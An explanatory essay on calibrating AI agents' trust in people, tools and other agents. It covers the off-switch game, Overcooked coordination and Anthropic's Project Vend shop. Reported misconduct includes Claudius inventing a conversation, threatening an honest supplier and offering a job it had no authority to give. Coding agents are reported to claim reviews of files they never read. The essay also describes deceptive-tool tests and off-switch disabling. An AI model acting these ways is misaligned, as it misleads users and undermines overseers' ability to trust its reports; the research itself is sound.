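Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never does better by disabling its off switch if the person always decides correctly. If the robot also thinks its action could turn out either good or bad, it does strictly better by asking the person first. But if it is certain that the action is worth 10, asking someone who sometimes errs can only lose part of that value. The robot also gains nothing by asking if the person's decision is as unrelated to the action's value as a power cut caused by lightning.

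The robot therefore needs to be unsure of what it should do and to have some confidence in the person. The paper's counterexample is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult in the car. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which the person first communicates a preference and the robot must interpret it. When the person has bounded rationality, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

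In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched how much it actually didn't know. More uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. A designer therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible.

### When the agent's own estimates are wrong

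These calculations use the agent's own estimate of the odds. Suppose an agent believes that the action has a 95% chance of being worth 10, and that the person errs 10% of the time. By its estimate, acting alone earns 9.25 and asking earns about 8.5, so it acts. If the real chance is only 50%, acting alone earns 2.5 and asking would have earned 4.25. An overconfident agent can therefore skip the question when asking would have earned more.

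An agent can also underrate the person. If it thinks they are wrong 40% of the time when the true figure is 10%, it will act without asking even when it knows the odds are 50-50. It will then never ask the questions that could show how reliable the person is. For some actions, such as irreversible payments, the designer should therefore require approval whatever the agent calculates.

The game also treats a wrongly stopped action as lost for good. In practice, a traveler who turns down a good hotel by mistake can often book it the next day. If the delay reduces the action's value from 10 to 8 instead of to 0, asking someone who is right only half the time yields 3.25 on average, which is still better than acting alone.

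Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list several limits of their analysis. The game consists of a single decision, and the person is the robot's only source of information about what is worth doing. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, look up the answer and then decide for itself. The argument also depends on the robot trying to serve the person, because a robot with a different goal has no reason to treat the person's decision as useful advice.

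### Cooking with a stranger

Competence matters in a different way when a person and an agent work side by side. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied agents that expect a partner to behave as they would. They built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. Some agents learned by *self-play*, practicing with copies of themselves.

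Self-play has produced very strong players of competitive games such as Go. In these games, an agent can safely expect perfect play from its opponent, because any mistake by the opponent helps the agent. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, such an agent expects 3 points and gets 7. In a shared task, a partner's mistake hurts both players. An agent that relies on a perfect partner to reach 8 points may end up with 1, the worst possible result.

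The researchers also trained an agent with a program that imitated people. They recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, then used some to build this program and the rest to build a separate imitation for testing. They then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played in five kitchens with one type of agent. In three kitchens, the agent trained with the imitation did better than the agents trained only with other AI agents, and in the other two it did about as well as the best of them.

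The self-play agents had developed habits that their human partners didn't share. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, so an agent would stand waiting for soup there while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they relied on everyone going round in the same direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. Practicing with the imitation human still prepared an agent better than practicing with a copy of itself, even though the imitation was a poor model of a person in some kitchens and never learned from its partner as real players did.

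Carroll and colleagues suspected that self-play might work better if an agent had to cope with many kitchens, since it would need more general habits. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report that varying the kitchens does help self-play agents work with new partners, but that varying the partners helps further. Their agent practiced in many kitchens with a range of partners, including some that had not finished training and played badly. In games with 73 people, it had the highest average score of six agents, and the players rated it the most adaptable. It had not trained in either of the two test kitchens, while four of the other five agents had trained in both.

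In a test with 40 people, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) found that agents generally scored lower with people than with other agents. The paper attributes this to differences in the players' experience of the game.

Large language models may help avoid a problem with self-play, in which agents learn habits that only their training partners share. In one kitchen in a newer version of the game, self-play agents averaged 172 points with their usual partners but 36 with agents from separate training runs. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that programs written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for the same kitchen scored 198 and 191 in the equivalent tests. The comparison included no human partners, so it doesn't show how well these programs would work with people.

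### Expecting people to calculate

An agent built on a language model starts with expectations about people that it learned in training. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured these expectations in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*. They asked several models from 2024 to predict 9,831 recorded choices that people had made between gambles, such as a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $10.

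When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about which gambles people would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 (1 would be perfect agreement) with always choosing the gamble that pays most on average. People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. The model's predictions were therefore much closer to the rule than to people's real choices, with which they had a correlation of about 0.61. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were noisier and no better overall. When GPT-4o was asked what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to what people had chosen.

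In another test, the models had to infer what someone liked from their choices. GPT-4o's inferences agreed almost perfectly with those of human judges (a correlation of 0.97). But people also tend to assume that others choose rationally, so an agent can seem to understand people well while making the same mistake.

A booking agent could make this mistake by reading too much into a single choice. Suppose a traveler picks a 6 a.m. flight over a similar one at noon, and the agent had thought either preference equally likely. If travelers pick the flight that suits them 95% of the time, the agent can be 95% sure that this one likes early flights. But if many travelers simply click on the first result, so that only 65% pick the flight that suits them, the agent can be only 65% sure and should ask before booking an early return flight.

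Later experiments used a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to, say, two thirds of the average. If people pick at random, the average will be about 50, so 33 is a good choice. If everyone else works that out, 22 is better, and a group of perfect reasoners would all pick 0. Real players stop after a step or two of this reasoning. In one experiment with students, nobody picked 0 and only 6% picked a number below 10.

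Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, gave five models the rules and a description of the opponents from 16 earlier experiments with people. All the models except a small version of Llama generally picked lower numbers than the human players had, which suggests that they expected more reasoning from their opponents than the human players did. The evidence is indirect because the opponents existed only in the instructions, which also described each model as having the same skills as its opponents.

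*AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, from HSE University, reports that the published version of the study included a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4, and that the models still tended to play "too smart". But they did adjust to descriptions of their opponents, picking numbers near 0 against people at game theory conferences and much higher ones against first-year students. A designer can use this by telling an agent who its customers are, and preferably how they have behaved in the past.

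*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) argues that the differences between people and models in such games have persisted across several generations of models. But it mostly concerns how models play, and a model that plays differently from people could still learn to predict them. The safest course for a designer is to test the model they plan to use on real decisions by their own customers.

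### The shop that gave away its stock

Good will is harder to test in a laboratory, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried testing it in its San Francisco office. In 2025, it put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop for staff there. The shop was little more than a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model, which the staff nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the company's chat system. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, did the physical work and acted as the wholesaler.

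Customers soon began testing Claudius and talked it into issuing numerous discount codes. It let other people use the codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. The cubes had become a craze after an employee asked for one as a joke, and Claudius quoted prices for them without checking what they cost. The shop's steepest loss came from buying a lot of metal cubes, which Claudius then priced below what it had paid.

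One employee asked why the shop offered staff a 25% discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

Some of its mistakes had nothing to do with trust, such as passing up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It did turn down requests for dangerous items, but Anthropic suspected that training as a helpful assistant had made the model "far too willing" to agree to customers' requests.

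Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The model could now look up what the shop had paid for each item, keep customer records, browse suppliers' websites and collect payment before placing an order. Its instructions also required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The prices and delivery times it quoted went up, but they were more realistic. Weeks in which the shop lost money became rare as the phase went on.

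Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, which had to approve financial decisions. The number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, each of which cost the shop even more than a discount. The manager rejected over 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have made money despite its manager, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

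We can't tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic made many of them during the same period and the staff had also grown tired of asking for discounts. Anthropic thought the required procedures were among the most effective changes, and they work without anyone having to judge a customer's character. If customers pay before the shop orders a cube, it matters much less whether they were serious about wanting it.

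Claudius remained easy to fool where there was no such procedure. When the staff were voting on a name for the manager, one employee claimed that their entire part of the organization supported one name, and Claudius believed it without evidence. It eventually announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive, and Anthropic had to step in. After another employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered them a job as a security officer, which it had no authority to do, at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

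These customers were unusual, since many of them were looking for weaknesses and had little to lose if they were caught. The results show how a determined person can exploit an agent, and say less about how often ordinary customers would try. A more realistic test may come from Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique where an AI agent handles hiring, prices and suppliers, as Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes. (Bargaining between two AI agents raises further problems.)

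### Suspecting honest people

Making an agent more suspicious has downsides too, and a brief episode with Claudius shows what they might be. During the first phase, it invented a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent person at Andon Labs. Anthropic reports that when a real employee of the company pointed this out, Claudius, which had given away tungsten for free, threatened to replace an honest partner with another supplier of restocking services.

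How suspicious an agent should be depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose a customer says that a $10 item never arrived and asks for a refund. If the claim is false, paying loses the shop $10. If it is true, the shop owes the money anyway, and refusing will cost it $30 in future business. Paying without proof is better if more than 25% of such claims are true (10/40). For a $500 item, with the same $30 in future business at stake, the threshold rises to about 94% (500/530).

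A shop should therefore usually believe customers who claim small sums. But if word gets round that the agent pays every claim, more people will make false ones, as happened with Claudius's discount codes. The agent can often avoid having to decide whether to believe a customer by looking up the delivery record, which takes a moment and doesn't require an honest customer to do anything.

How far an agent should trust a claim also depends on what the claim is about. A traveler who says they prefer an aisle seat knows their own preference best and has nothing to gain by lying, so the agent can act on it. A customer who says a manager has approved a half-price sale is making a claim about someone else's decision and gains if the agent believes it, so the agent should ask the manager.

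Even an agent that trusts its user completely can ask too many questions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) warns that an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful, and that users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval. Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often, which suggests that it asks more when there is more to be unsure about. But the figure includes any unnecessary questions it asked. According to Anthropic, the industry has no rigorous standard test of how reliably agents report their uncertainty.

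Asking a person too many questions can make them worse at checking an agent's actions. In the off-switch example, someone who reads each request carefully and errs 10% of the time raises the average result from 2.5 to 4.25. If by the fortieth request of the day they are approving everything without reading it, the average falls back to 2.5, the same as if the agent had never asked, and the interruptions still take up their time.

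One remedy is to ask about the whole plan at once. Anthropic's coding agent has a mode in which it shows the user everything it intends to do. The user can edit the plan before approving it and can still interrupt later. The agent booking the trip to Vienna could show the traveler a single page with the dates, hotel, total price and cancellation terms. It would need to ask again only if one of these changed before it paid.

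## Setting assumptions about tools

The page the traveler approves may contain errors from the tools that supplied its contents. If a search returned last year's conference dates, the traveler may approve a room for the wrong week. People often hesitate when unsure, but a tool usually returns a wrong answer in the same format as a right one. The agent therefore needs a default assumption about how reliable each tool is, and experiments from 2026 suggest that agents built on language models often trust tools too much.

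### Planting false answers

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools and replaced the true results with plausible false ones.

In the first task, the agents used web search to answer 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results to support an answer that was out of date or easy to confuse with the right one, such as a former German chancellor instead of the current one. In the second task, the agents summarized documents with the help of a sub-agent, a language model that takes on part of a job and reports back. Each of the sub-agent's summaries contained one false main claim. In the third task, the agents solved 300 arithmetic problems with a code executor, which runs programs that the agent writes. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the executor's output by a factor between 1.01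 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

The *adoption rate* is how often an agent's final answer contains false content that a tool returned. The *override rate* is the adoption rate on questions that the agent answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three tries. The table gives averages for the 14 models.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
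|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

How often a model adopts false tool results can depend on the tool. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of the false code results but 67.7% of the false search results.

The agents caught some crude errors. They adopted 14.7% of code results with the wrong sign, compared with 56.3% of those with the right sign. When search results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, the agents still adopted it 12.6% of the time.

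The researchers also gave 90 of the search questions to four stronger models: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They adopted 49% to 59% of the false results, and their override rates were 33% to 40%. The differences among the four models mean little with so few questions.

Tool errors reduced accuracy more when a task needed two tools. Six models had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. They got more than 98% of these tasks right when the tools returned correct results, but only 20% to 26% when both returned false ones.

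### Why override matters more than adoption

A high adoption rate doesn't prove that an agent trusts a tool too much. Agents use tools because they lack information. Six of the models answered about 53% of the search questions correctly from memory and 94% with true search results, so they had good reason to believe what they found. An agent that doesn't know who won yesterday's match has no grounds for rejecting a plausible false report. The override rate leaves out most such cases because it counts only questions that the agent could have answered correctly by ignoring the tool.

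Adoption rose from 59.7% for facts that never change to 76.6% for fast-changing ones, but override stayed between 53.6% and 56.1%. The extra adoption came mainly from questions that the agents couldn't answer anyway.

The override rate has flaws too. Some correct answers are lucky guesses. In another test, with multiple-choice questions about long documents, the override rate was 91.9%, but the agents got only about 40% of the questions right unaided. With four options, random guessing would get at least two of three tries right on about 16% of questions. An agent may also have good reason to prefer fresh search results to an old memory, even if the memory is right.

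That excuse doesn't apply to facts that can't change. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after reading false search results. The 33.5% override rate for the code executor is also hard to defend, because arithmetic doesn't go out of date.

The agents may have adopted the false numbers partly out of obedience, since the prompt told them to use the executor. When six of the models received the same numbers from the user instead of from a tool, their adoption rate fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. The two conditions differed in more than the source of the numbers, but the result shows that these models could reject them. For search results, changing the source made almost no difference (75.4% from the tool and 77.4% from the user).

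### Noticing an error and passing it on

Agents sometimes adopt a false result after noticing that something is wrong. Yang and colleagues could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. When these models adopted a false code result, their reasoning referred to a conflict in 88% and 96% of runs, respectively, though some conflicts concerned only rounding or formatting. Their reasoning contained the correct value in 73% and 64% of those runs. But across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the answers that contained false search or code results included a warning to the user, or 1.5% without Muse-Glimmer-30B.

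An owner therefore can't take an agent's silence as a sign that it found no problem. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which a calculator returns 29 and the agent continues with the correct value of 30 without mentioning the error. The answer is right, but nobody learns that the calculator is broken. Thomson and Schinazi saw the same problem in programs that tolerate faulty messages. A designer can avoid it by having the agent log every conflict between its own reasoning and a tool's result.

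### What the remedies achieve

The easiest remedy to apply is an extra instruction in the prompt. Yang and colleagues tried three on six models. They instructed the agent to weigh each result against what it already knew ("compare"), to run one different kind of check if a result conflicted with its knowledge ("verify"), or to report conflicts to the user ("disclose"). In the table, "accuracy" is how often the agent was right when the tool returned true results, and "adoption" is how often it used false ones.

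| Tool and measure | No extra instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Search: adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent: accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent: adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code: accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code: adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

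"Verify" is the best starting point because it reduced adoption of false results for all three tools without making the agents less accurate. "Compare" reduced adoption more for search and sub-agents, but it can also raise false alarms. For search, it lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when results were true and lowered adoption by 7.8 points when they were false. Even if every avoided adoption led to a right answer, "Compare" would improve overall accuracy for search only if about 30% or more of the results were false.

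Almost all of the accuracy lost in search came from Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. It also came across the planted results much less often, so it had probably stopped using search on many questions. The other five models averaged 94.8%, compared with 94.9% without the instruction. A designer whose model behaves like those five might do well with the "compare" instruction.

Labels had a smaller effect. When the researchers marked each false search result as having low reliability and told the agents to consider the label, adoption fell from 75.4% to 70.3%. Naming a source, such as Reuters or Reddit, lowered it to between 71% and 72%. The researchers labeled only false results, so the test doesn't show whether a "low" label would also make agents reject true ones.

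Training produced mixed results. The next table shows the change in percentage points for three models after four kinds of training on search questions.

| Training | Qwen3-30B: accuracy | Qwen3-30B: adoption | GPT-OSS-20B: accuracy | GPT-OSS-20B: adoption | Gemma-4-31B: accuracy | Gemma-4-31B: adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying good answers to true results | −1.2 | −1.2 | −11.0 | +12.1 | −7.2 | −6.1 |
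| The same, plus examples of resisting false results | −2.2 | −4.5 | −8.9 | +9.7 | −3.6 | +4.4 |
| Learning to prefer resisting over adopting, from pairs of answers | −1.7 | −4.8 | −0.7 | −1.4 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| Earning rewards for correct answers | −0.7 | −2.5 | +0.2 | +2.4 | 0.0 | +0.8 |

Training on pairs of answers was the only method that reduced adoption in all three models with little loss of accuracy. Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance. Training Gemma-4-12B to imitate a teacher model cut its accuracy from 93.1% to 73.0% or lower and slightly raised adoption. The training sets were small (327 pairs of answers, for example), so training on larger sets might work better.

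Among code results that a model had accepted, a simple classifier could distinguish true from false almost perfectly using the model's internal activity. The researchers then pushed this activity in the direction associated with false results. A mild push lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption rate from 58% to 45% on 100 problems and left its accuracy with true results at 100%. With the strongest push, adoption fell to 3%, but the model solved only 10 of the 100 problems when the results were true. For the other two models, the mild push lowered adoption by only 3 or 4 points and accuracy with true results by 1 point.

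### Do stronger models defer more?

In these tests, the larger model adopted fewer plausible false results in 13 of 15 comparisons with a smaller model of the same family. Three months earlier, however, *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) had reported that stronger models deferred more to tools.

Wang and Vemuri had agents sort scientific papers into 40 subject areas. The agents could call a graph neural network trained to predict a paper's subject partly from its citation links. In the Qwen2.5 family, the agent's answer matched the network's 60% of the time for a model with 1.5 billion parameters (a rough measure of size), 97% for one with 3 billion and 98% for one with 7 billion. The network could also supply a score that warned of likely errors, but in 83% of cases the largest model made a single call and never checked the score.

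Several differences in study design probably explain the conflict. Wang and Vemuri used a genuine tool and counted every time the model's answer matched the tool's, whether the tool was right or wrong, so agreement rises as a model gets better at calling the tool and copying its answer. The 1.5-billion-parameter model often disagreed with the tool, but its accuracy was 12 to 28 points lower than the tool's, so its disagreement wasn't healthy skepticism.

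Deferring to the network was also fairly sensible in this task. Across three groups of papers, from hardest to easiest, the network classified 30%, 44% and 71% correctly, while the largest model alone classified 16%, 20% and 42% correctly. In the planted-error tests, however, every altered result was false, so deferring could only hurt.

The models were also much smaller. Wang and Vemuri's largest had 7 billion parameters, while the smallest model of stated size in the later study had 12 billion. Deference may increase while models are learning to use tools and decrease once they know enough to spot errors, but nobody has tested this on the same task across the full range of model sizes. The prompt, which told the agents to consult their tools before answering, also matters, as does the model family. Two other models of about 7 billion parameters, Mistral and OLMo 2, agreed with the network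 only 53% and 60% of the time, though they too were less accurate than the network.

Wang and Vemuri also found that a stronger model can lose more by deferring to the network. On the easiest papers, the 7-billion model could have reached 81% by using a simpler tool that listed the subjects of linked papers, but it followed the network and got 71%. An agent that always picked the right source would have beaten it by 22 points, compared with 12 points for the 3-billion model. No real agent can choose that well. The researchers' best methods, which used signals such as the network's confidence score, recovered only about a sixth to a third of the possible gain across all papers.

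### When a tool is worse than none

An agent that defers to a bad tool may do worse than one with no tool at all. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, ran the same agents with true results, with misleading results and with none. If T, M and N are the agent's scores in these three conditions, the tool does more harm than good once the share of questions with misleading results exceeds

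(T − N) / (T − M)

The last column of the table applies this formula to their results. It assumes that the results for a given question are either all true or all misleading.

| Task and model | True results | No results | Misleading results | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| Multi-step questions, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
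| Fact checking, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 23% |
| Word problems with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 45% |

GPT-4o could answer more of the multi-step questions on its own than Qwen2.5-7B, so true search results helped it less and misleading ones could hurt it more. An established search service is unlikely to mislead an agent on a fifth of all questions, but it might do so on a fifth of one kind, such as questions about the opening hours of small museums.

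The damage depended on search continuing to return misleading results. When only the first search misled Qwen2.5-7B and later ones returned true results, it scored 39.1, far above its score with no results. GPT-4o also scored very low partly because it persisted, using nearly all of its eight permitted steps on average. An agent that gave up after two or three useless searches, answered from memory and told the user so would probably have done better.

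Warning the agents that results might be unreliable raised their scores by only 1 to 6 points. The researchers also tried repeating each search and discarding the results if the two attempts disagreed. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by up to 5.9 points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by up to 4.8, apparently because Llama had too little knowledge to answer without the results. An agent needs something better to rely on before it rejects a result. When 70% of results were misleading, discarding them raised Qwen's success rate by 28 points on questions it could answer from memory, but not on those it couldn't.

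Repeating a search also works only if the errors differ from one attempt to the next. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, found that retries helped agents when a data tool made a single error. When the tool kept making errors, agents sometimes adopted the wrong answer even after checking. That is why "verify" asks for a different kind of check. (Recovering from a tool fault is a separate problem.)

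Zhang and colleagues tested models from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. The formula still applies, and a designer can get the values for it by testing an agent with true, false and missing results.

### Why searching makes agents too sure

Agents may also be more confident in wrong answers after a search. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, asked Qwen2.5-3B how sure it was of its answers. On a set of general knowledge questions, its average confidence in wrong answers was 88% without tools and 95% after training to use search. On competition mathematics, that average fell from 97% without tools to 87% after training to use code.

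The researchers suggest that code reduced the model's overconfidence because code often fails visibly. A program with a mistake may crash or return an error message, so the agent can see that something is wrong. A search almost always returns something, often with many of the same words as the query, and the agent may treat having searched as evidence for its answer. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly, and their comparison used only one small model. Even with code, that model was still 87% sure of its wrong answers in mathematics.

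The explanation fits the results from planted errors. The altered programs ran without error messages, and agents adopted more than a third of the programs' false outputs. A designer should therefore not treat a clean run as evidence that the output is correct, though a crash is still useful evidence of a problem.

Training can make an agent's confidence more accurate. Let q be the agent's stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and let β₁ and β₂ be positive weights. Xuan and colleagues used this reward:

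- for a correct answer, 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²)
- for a wrong answer, −β₂ × q²

If both weights are 1, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.01 at 10%, while a correct answer always earns at least 1. A simpler reward gave 0 for any answer with zero confidence, whether right or wrong. An agent could therefore avoid penalties by reporting zero confidence, and had less reason to look for the right answer. A model trained that way got 22% of the general knowledge questions right, compared with 43% after ordinary training for search. With the new reward it got 46% right, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 53 to 30 points.

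### Tools that behave well until it matters

A deliberately deceptive tool can return good results until the agent relies on it for something important. In *Trust No Tool*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) built 1,970 test cases, including harmless counterparts of the deceptive ones. In each case, the agent made three trial calls, and a defense then had to allow or block the final action.

| Defense | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
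|---|---|---|
| Three existing safeguards (each) | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 as a judge, with the full record | 22.2% | 80.4% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B, final action only | 4.5% | 89.0% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B, final action and summary of the tool's record | 4.6% | 18.8% |
| Trained Mistral-7B, final action and summary of the tool's record | 4.2% | 5.0% |

The two Llama rows show how much the record helps. The final action often looked similar in harmful and harmless cases, so a model given only that action blocked nearly everything. The trained models had an advantage over GPT-5.4, which had not been trained on similar cases.

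On unfamiliar tools, the trained defense allowed 2.4% of harmful actions but blocked 25.5% of harmless ones. One of the three safeguards that had allowed everything did nearly as well there, allowing 8.3% and blocking 26.7%, so how the defenses rank depends heavily on the test cases. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the trained defense would block about 255 harmless actions for each harmful one attempted. That many false alarms might be acceptable when checking large bank transfers, but not when checking every search.

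The test cases were also artificial, with only three trial calls and a choice between allowing and blocking. Where possible, the agent should also limit the harm an unfamiliar tool could do, for example by giving it a payment card with a low limit.

### Defaults for each type of tool

These results support different default assumptions for different tools. The table gives one set, which a designer should adjust for how reliable each tool has been and how serious a mistake would be.

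| Tool | Default assumption | Check before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator or code executor | A result is right if the program ran cleanly and the sign and size make sense | Calculate important figures a second way |
| Web search for a stable fact | A result that contradicts the agent's knowledge may be wrong | Search for an independent source with a different query |
| Web search for a changing fact | A result is probably more current than the agent's memory, but may be out of date | Find the date and the original source |
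| Sub-agent | Its report may be wrong or incomplete | Read the passages that decide the answer |
| Trained predictor, such as a fraud score | It is as accurate as its record on similar cases | Look at its confidence and any warning score |
| Unfamiliar outside tool | It may be hostile when an action can't be undone | Review its record and limit the possible loss |

The basic rule for when a check is worth the effort also applies to tools. An agent booking the trip to Vienna can accept a search result about the city's best cafés, because a mistake would matter very little to the traveler. It should confirm the conference dates on the organizer's website, since every booking depends on them. If it uses a program to convert a hotel price into euros, it can multiply rounded figures as a rough check. That would catch an error of a factor of two, but not an error of 1%.

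Sub-agents need care because their reports may also misdescribe what they did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested coding agents that had to review a set of files. The agents left some files unread in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs their final report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. The agents wrote these reports for users, but a sub-agent's report to another agent may well have the same problem. Checking everything would defeat the purpose of delegating, as *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) points out. Instead, if a sub-agent reports that a hotel allows free cancellation, the agent can ask for the exact clause and find it in the hotel's terms, without reading the rest.

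Newer models may need fewer checks, but these five studies don't show whether they do. None of them tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 were tested with planted errors only in search, and the studies tried the instructions, labels and training methods only on other models.

Before choosing a default, a designer can run a small version of the test by taking 50 questions that the agent reliably answers without help, planting a false tool result for each, and counting how many answers change. If none do, the true override rate for questions of that kind is probably below about 6%. The designer should also run the agent with true results, because an agent that ignored its tools would pass the first test. If the agent often adopts the false results, the designer can use ordinary code to hold back any payment until a second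 source confirms the date and price.

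## Setting assumptions about other AI agents

Another AI agent can fail in all the ways a tool can, but it also chooses its own actions, partly by guessing what its partner will do. Two agents can therefore fail even if they have the same goal. Suppose two friends have seats in rows 12 and 20 on a flight and ask their agents to seat them together. If each agent moves its own traveler to the other's row, the friends swap rows and are still apart. The agents needed a convention, such as moving whoever booked later.

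### Teammates who have never met

In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) used the term *ad hoc teamwork* for working with unfamiliar partners. They describe strangers in a park who rush to help an injured cyclist but don't all speak the same language. Somebody should call an ambulance and somebody should check the cyclist's breathing, but nobody knows who has a phone or who knows first aid. The researchers challenged their field to build an agent that can cope with such situations, including when its teammates are old programs that nobody can change.

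They also proposed a test in which the tester takes a team that can do the task, replaces one random member with the new agent and measures how well the team does. After many rounds with different teams and tasks, the tester compares the total score with that of a rival agent that took the same places. The result holds only for the pool of teammates used, so an agent that does well among competent partners may do badly among clumsy ones.

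A good teammate sometimes has to do something that looks wasteful. Stone and colleagues describe two players, a teacher and a learner, who take turns at a slot machine with three levers. The teacher knows each lever's average payout. The learner can't reach the best lever and always pulls whichever of the other two has paid more so far.

Suppose the best lever always gives 10 points, the second gives 20 points 40% of the time and otherwise nothing, and the third always gives 3. If the learner tried the second lever once and got nothing, it will stick to the third. The teacher can pull the second lever to show that it sometimes gives points. The team loses 2 points on average by doing this, because the second lever averages 8 points instead of 10. But if the teacher gets the 20 points, the learner will switch to the second lever for at least its next five turns and gain about 5 points on each.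 With five rounds left, the demonstration therefore raises the learner's total by 10 points on average (0.4 × 25).

The teacher can work this out only because it knows how the learner chooses. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) studied agents that know nothing about each other's habits and have no time to learn them. In their simplest game, two such agents each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

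An agent that trains with a copy of itself will settle on one of the nine levers that pay more than the 0.9 lever. Another agent trained in the same way may settle on a different one, so the two match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would score much higher if both pulled the 0.9 lever, which is the only one they can both single out.

### Hanabi with strangers

Hu and colleagues' training method, *other-play*, leads agents to the 0.9 lever. It pairs an agent with a partner for whom someone has randomly relabeled everything that the rules treat as interchangeable. Let π₁ and π₂ be the two players' strategies, φ a random relabeling and J the average score. The method looks for the strategies that maximize

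E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

A habit such as "always pull the third lever" scores badly under this rule, because the partner's third lever is usually a different one.

The researchers tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25 points. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and they use a limited number of hints to tell each other about colors and numbers. The colors are interchangeable, so other-play shuffles them. In the table, a "stranger" is an agent from a separate training run of the same method.

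| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with practice at predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The first column gives almost no indication of the problems in the second. Ordinary self-play agents had invented private codes. For example, one agent hinted a particular color to mean "discard your first card", but an agent it had not trained with took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

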